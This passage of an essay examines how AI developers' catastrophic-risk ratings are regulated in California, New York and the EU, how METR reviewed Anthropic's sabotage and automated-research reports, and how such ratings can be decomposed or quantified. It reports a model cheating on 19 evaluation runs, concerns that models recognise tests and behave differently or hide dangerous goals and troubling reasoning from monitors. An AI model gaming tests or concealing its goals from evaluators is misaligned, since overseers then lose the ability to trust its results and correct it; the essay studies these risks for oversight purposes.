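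Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The Act exempts these documents from public records requests, so if a developer included a probability in its summary, the public would have no right to see it.

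SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. This probably discourages developers from publishing numerical estimates. A prosecutor could compare a published figure of 1 in 10,000 with a figure of 1 in 100 in an internal email, but would find it harder to prove that describing the risk as "low" was false.

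New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office will publish its own reports, so the public may learn more than the companies choose to disclose. Neither state requires developers to give a probability of catastrophe.

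### The European Union's request for an estimate

The EU AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring a catastrophe estimate. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

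The Act leaves the method to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. That chapter, published in July 2025, requires companies that follow it to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They can express these estimates in words or numbers. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a numerical range. Companies also have to allow a margin of safety for the limits of their evidence, though the code does not specify how large it should be.

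Companies send their frameworks and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore hold probability estimates that the public has not seen, which would be the clearest modern case of estimates going only to a regulator.

| Law or agreement | What companies must assess | What the public sees | What goes only to officials | Probability required? |
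|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, much as in California | Information on safety policies | Incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act and its code | Probability and severity of systemic risks | Summaries, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports | Yes, but words are enough |
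| White House accord | Nothing by law | Nothing by law | Nothing by law | No |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little to this. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could learn a great deal about whether a company follows its own procedures, but a company can follow them all and still run a large risk, as NASA did before the *Challenger* disaster.

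### Where the comparison with colliders and reactors fails

At AI developers, as at CERN and in the nuclear industry, the people who run the project also write the risk assessment and decide how to word it. CERN could defend giving no number by arguing that physics ruled the disaster out. An AI developer that warns investors about existential risk, and rates the risk from its own models above negligible, can no longer argue that disaster is ruled out. It can still argue that nobody can estimate the probability well enough, or that publishing an estimate would do harm.

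The NRC can refuse to license a reactor if it finds the safety analysis inadequate. California and New York mainly require developers to publish and follow policies that they write themselves. The European Commission has stronger powers, including fines, but a company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

AI models also change much faster than a collider does. The RHIC panel assessed a machine whose energy and planned running time it knew in advance. Anthropic's February report concentrated on Opus 4.6, and by 7 April the company was assessing Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. The August report describes the situation on 15 July. It was published on 14 August and does not cover Opus 5, which Anthropic had already released by then. A numerical estimate of catastrophe would go out of date as quickly as a verbal rating does, but it would at least let readers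 see how much the risk had changed.

Frequent change also makes past experience less useful. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because a similar predecessor was widely used without showing signs of them. It accepts that it cannot use this argument for all future models. Areva had a similar difficulty when the record of older reactors could not establish the safety of its new design, but an AI developer faces this problem several times a year. Its tests also become less useful. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models.

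Competition affects both what developers disclose and how they justify the risk. If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, its policy allows it to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then explain in a report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public, and both the board and the Trust have to approve the report. Anthropic says it has not reached that situation yet. Brookhaven never made the comparable argument that it should run RHIC because a less careful laboratory would otherwise build one.

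A company making this argument would need to know how dangerous its rivals' models are, but the rivals publish only test scores and judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody can convert these into comparable levels of risk. A company that reports an increase in risk also draws press coverage for it. Axios titled its article on the August report "Anthropic sees AI risks rising", although the report gives no reason to think that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than those of companies that publish no rating. California and New York could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to rate the same harms over the same period on the same scale, but their laws let each company choose its own thresholds and wording.

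## Outside attempts to check or rebuild AI developers' risk ratings

Each developer chooses its own scale, so outsiders have no common scale for checking whether a "low" rating is right. Reviewers with access to a company's private evidence can judge whether it supports the rating. Readers without that access can analyze the published argument to see which claims the others depend on. Outsiders can also ask informed people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, or build a numerical model of how one would happen.

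| Method | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| External review | Unpublished documents, answers from staff and the company's cooperation | A second opinion on the rating and the evidence for it |
| Decomposition of the public text | The published report | The claims on which the rating depends |
| Personal and survey probabilities | People willing to give a number | A probability, usually for AI in general |
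| Quantitative modelling | A scenario and an estimate for each step | A probability or a rate, with a range |

### What reviewers with private access found

METR published reviews of three Anthropic documents between October 2025 and May 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers the company's practice report on Claude Opus 4. The reviewers had the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data and a shared channel for questioning staff. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgment would depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

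Anthropic had to correct one of those answers, and a reader of the report's public version could hardly have discovered the error. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for troubling thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes harmless-looking reasoning less reassuring. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

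METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one volunteer's account is weak evidence of the company's honesty. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

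METR agreed with Anthropic's rating. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Bowman and colleagues say the reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and to support changes in how Anthropic trains its models. But METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the same document, so it defined these terms no more firmly than Anthropic did.

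The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, followed in March 2026 and covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and put more than two dozen questions to the company. It again agreed with the rating, "very low but not negligible". However, it fully agreed with only two of the four main claims behind the rating, mostly agreed with a third, and was "uncertain" about the fourth, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

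METR worried most that a model might recognise a test and behave differently, which would make good results less informative. It also had evidence of minor misbehaviour, as Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor. METR had not checked the two models in the same way, however. The cheating suggested that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other problems, though it was not a sign of a plan to cause a catastrophe.

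The private evidence eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might encourage power-seeking, but the scan failed on 4 percent of them. METR downgraded its objection after the company told it that staff had looked over the unscanned ones. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete a suspicious task unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

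### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

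The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 1 in 10,000. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

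Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model met the threshold, after contacting five who had initially answered differently. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which means Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed these employees hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so the follow-up could only shift the results toward less danger.

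METR also found a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger that Anthropic had described. Even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, a model might still greatly speed up AI development by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people decided what to study.

METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

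In terms of the argument-failure formula, METR thought that Anthropic's argument was weak but that the danger was very low if it failed. That is reassuring for Opus 4.6, but for its next model Anthropic can reuse only the argument, not the evidence that made up for its weakness. That evidence included months of public use, which no model has before its release and which a model kept inside the company, such as Model 2, will never have. Much of the evidence was also unavailable in February, so Anthropic gave a rating that turned out to be reasonable before it had shown good grounds for it.

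### From May to November

METR wrote a second version of the May review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. In August, Anthropic offered more concrete evidence from a test built from technical problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. According to thezvi, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of the test problems, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The company also said AI was speeding up its research, but the pace had not yet doubled. The threshold in its policy is a doubling due to AI.

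METR then spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It read both the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

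METR measured the acceleration with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used largely as an assistant to human researchers who remained in control. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking a similar possibility. The May verdict could still be right, because it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, while the new figures include several stronger models that Anthropic has not released.

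After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The published figures are inconclusive. The central estimate is slightly below a doubling and includes some acceleration that did not come from AI, but the top of the interval is well above a doubling. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold matters because its policy requires outside review only for a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and then only if the redactions are important enough.

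In November, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to METR, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the March review, the redacted material had made little difference to METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is stronger, because faster development elsewhere would add to the danger METR was assessing, but readers still have to trust METR on the most important part of the analysis.

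Anthropic has given up some of its control over what reviewers publish. For the reviews of March and May 2026, it had a general right to veto publication but did not use it, though METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how the company trains its models. Even an unused veto can matter, because the public cannot know about a review that never appeared. Anthropic had reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that the reviews were under way.

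On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of customer data, privileged information and some details of model design.

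METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. One organisation assessing four companies can ask each the same questions, which partly provides the common scale that the companies' own reports lack.

### Taking the published argument apart

Readers without private access can still examine the structure of an argument. Anthropic's August report makes this easier than most because it treats the risk from misalignment as a sum of parts. The central part of the report covers misalignment the company already knows about, hidden misalignment that would affect most of a model's behaviour, and hidden misalignment that would appear only in certain situations. For each, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company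 would fail to prevent.

Outside readers have traced several of the "low" ratings to the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A hypothetical example shows how much the ratings depend on this claim. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a severe hidden fault, then checks for one and finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1 percent if the checks would catch such a fault nine times out of ten, but stays at 10 percent if they could not catch it at all.

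The other two quantities would probably be worse in that case too, because a fault that nobody can see has more time to do harm, and staff cannot stop it until they notice it. Suppose the company is 95 percent confident that its checks work. The table measures harm as a share of one full catastrophe.

| Quantity | If the checks work (95 percent) | If they do not (5 percent) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
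| Chance of a severe hidden fault | 1% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Harm if there is one | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Share of the harm not prevented | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| All three multiplied | 0.01% | 4.5% | 0.23% |

If the company takes for granted its main assumption, that the checks work, it estimates the risk at 0.01 percent. Allowing for a 5 percent chance that they do not work raises the estimate to 0.23 percent, more than twenty times as much. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from that 5 percent case.

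Allowing for doubt in each quantity separately and then multiplying the three averages in the last column gives 0.024 percent, about a tenth of the correct figure. The result is too low because all three quantities get worse together when the checks fail. Multiplying the averages treats them as independent, as if well-hidden harm were no harder to stop.

thezvi makes a similar point about one of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic thinks it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm even from hidden misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour. thezvi disagrees, because such misalignment could exist only if the company had failed to detect it, and a company that has failed to detect a problem has probably not fixed it either. The right question is how well the safeguards would work in a world where the tests had already failed, and the safeguards' record in ordinary use says little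 about that.

Anthropic chose the eight pathways to catastrophe on its list and then thought hard about how to deal with them. Showing that each one is unlikely or preventable is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about pathways not on the list. thezvi would find Anthropic's argument more convincing if the company had tested its safeguards on dangers it had not considered in advance. NASA's experience supports this worry, since connections that nobody had designed or analysed destroyed both lost Shuttles.

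Taking the argument apart this way helps show where new evidence would be most useful. Here the weak point is the claim about detection. METR, which had very different access, had been uncertain about a very similar claim for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. The method does not produce a probability, however. thezvi agreed that a near-term catastrophe was unlikely but was inclined to call the risk "medium", and he came away modestly less reassured because he had expected stronger arguments. Another reader could accept the same analysis and keep the "low" rating.

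### Probabilities from individuals and surveys

The most quoted estimates come from individuals, such as Dario Amodei's 25 percent, or from groups, such as the AI experts' 3 percent in the 2022 forecasting tournament. These figures don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's rating of "low", because they cover every developer's models, including models not yet built, while the rating covers only Anthropic's present models.

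Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 25 percent and divides the risk equally among five companies. If the danger is the same every year, each company's share for the first year is about 1 in 180. If the danger doubles every year as models improve, most of it comes at the end of the decade, and each company's share for the first year is only about 1 in 18,000. Because both figures are consistent with the 25 percent estimate, an executive can give an alarming number in an interview and sincerely approve a "low" rating soon afterward.

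The estimates also cover different harms. Amodei's figure is for a disastrous outcome, the tournament's is for extinction, and Anthropic's rating is for a model's contribution to a catastrophe that might also require other events. A forecaster may also assume that governments will step in or that safety research will succeed, while a risk report describes the safeguards a company has now. To compare a forecast with a risk report, an outsider would have to ask the forecaster how the risk is spread over time, how much comes from each company, and what it depends on.

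Combining several people's estimates also requires choosing between the median and the average. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 5. The median is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 4 percent, more than forty times higher. The median limits the effect of one badly mistaken expert, while the average is the better guide to expected deaths if each expert is equally likely to be right. If a survey's published results include only one of these figures, readers can't see how much the answer depends on the choice.

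Employees know the models and safeguards in detail, so they could answer a question much closer to the one a risk report is meant to answer. But METR doubts that they are good judges of how AI affects their own work, partly because of its earlier experiments with software developers. In the November figures, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, since research also depends on computing power and waiting for results. But an estimate of the pace of progress based directly on the staff's answers would have been far too high.

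A better survey would name the models, the harm and the time period, and let employees give any probability. It would also be anonymous, so that nobody could follow up only the worrying answers. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about the same risk that the company had rated.

### Building a number from scenarios

Max Tegmark, a physicist who studied vacuum decay with Nick Bostrom, has called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, whose risk limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test has no known calculation behind it. An AI company would have to show how it calculated its figure.

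The name "constant" is slightly misleading, because the probability would depend on the model and its safeguards. A company would have to recalculate it for each new system, just as Anthropic has to revise its ratings. Tegmark's question is also about systems more powerful than today's, so even a good answer would not show whether "low" is the right rating for Mythos 5.

The risk that people will misuse present models is easier to estimate. An analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into steps and asks experts to estimate each one with and without AI, much as engineers do in a probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose that 20 groups a year seriously attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That gives a 0.2 percent chance of a successful attack each year. If experts think an AI model would raise the number of groups to 30 and each group's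 chance to 1 in 5,000, that chance rises to 0.6 percent. The model would add 0.4 percentage points, or 4,000 expected deaths a year.

This method is useful because a critic can reject one step and keep the rest. Someone who thinks the original chance of success was ten times lower than estimated can change that number, and the AI model then adds only 400 expected deaths a year. The model still triples the risk, so two people can agree on how much AI multiplies the danger while disagreeing about how large the danger is. Gryphon Scientific's work on altered viruses also left the size of the danger unsettled.

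Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of AI forecasts applies to many of the inputs. If experts are guessing at each step, the product of their guesses is still a guess, and experts who have read the same papers may make the same mistakes.

The method works best where there are records to check it against. An analyst can compare a model's predictions with actual cases of ordinary fraud and cyberattacks, but attacks that kill a million people are too rare for this. An analyst can also leave out a scenario that turns out to matter, as Anthropic might have done with its eight pathways. The total covers only the scenarios included, so a low total does not show that the overall risk is low.

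Measurements of automated research cannot yet provide a probability of catastrophe. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the past year is based on test scores and has a stated range. To turn it into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would also need to know how likely the acceleration is to continue and how likely a much faster pace is to end in disaster. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning. The worst case it describes is a year of progress equivalent to increasing the computing behind its models between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold, and it has not published a probability for that.
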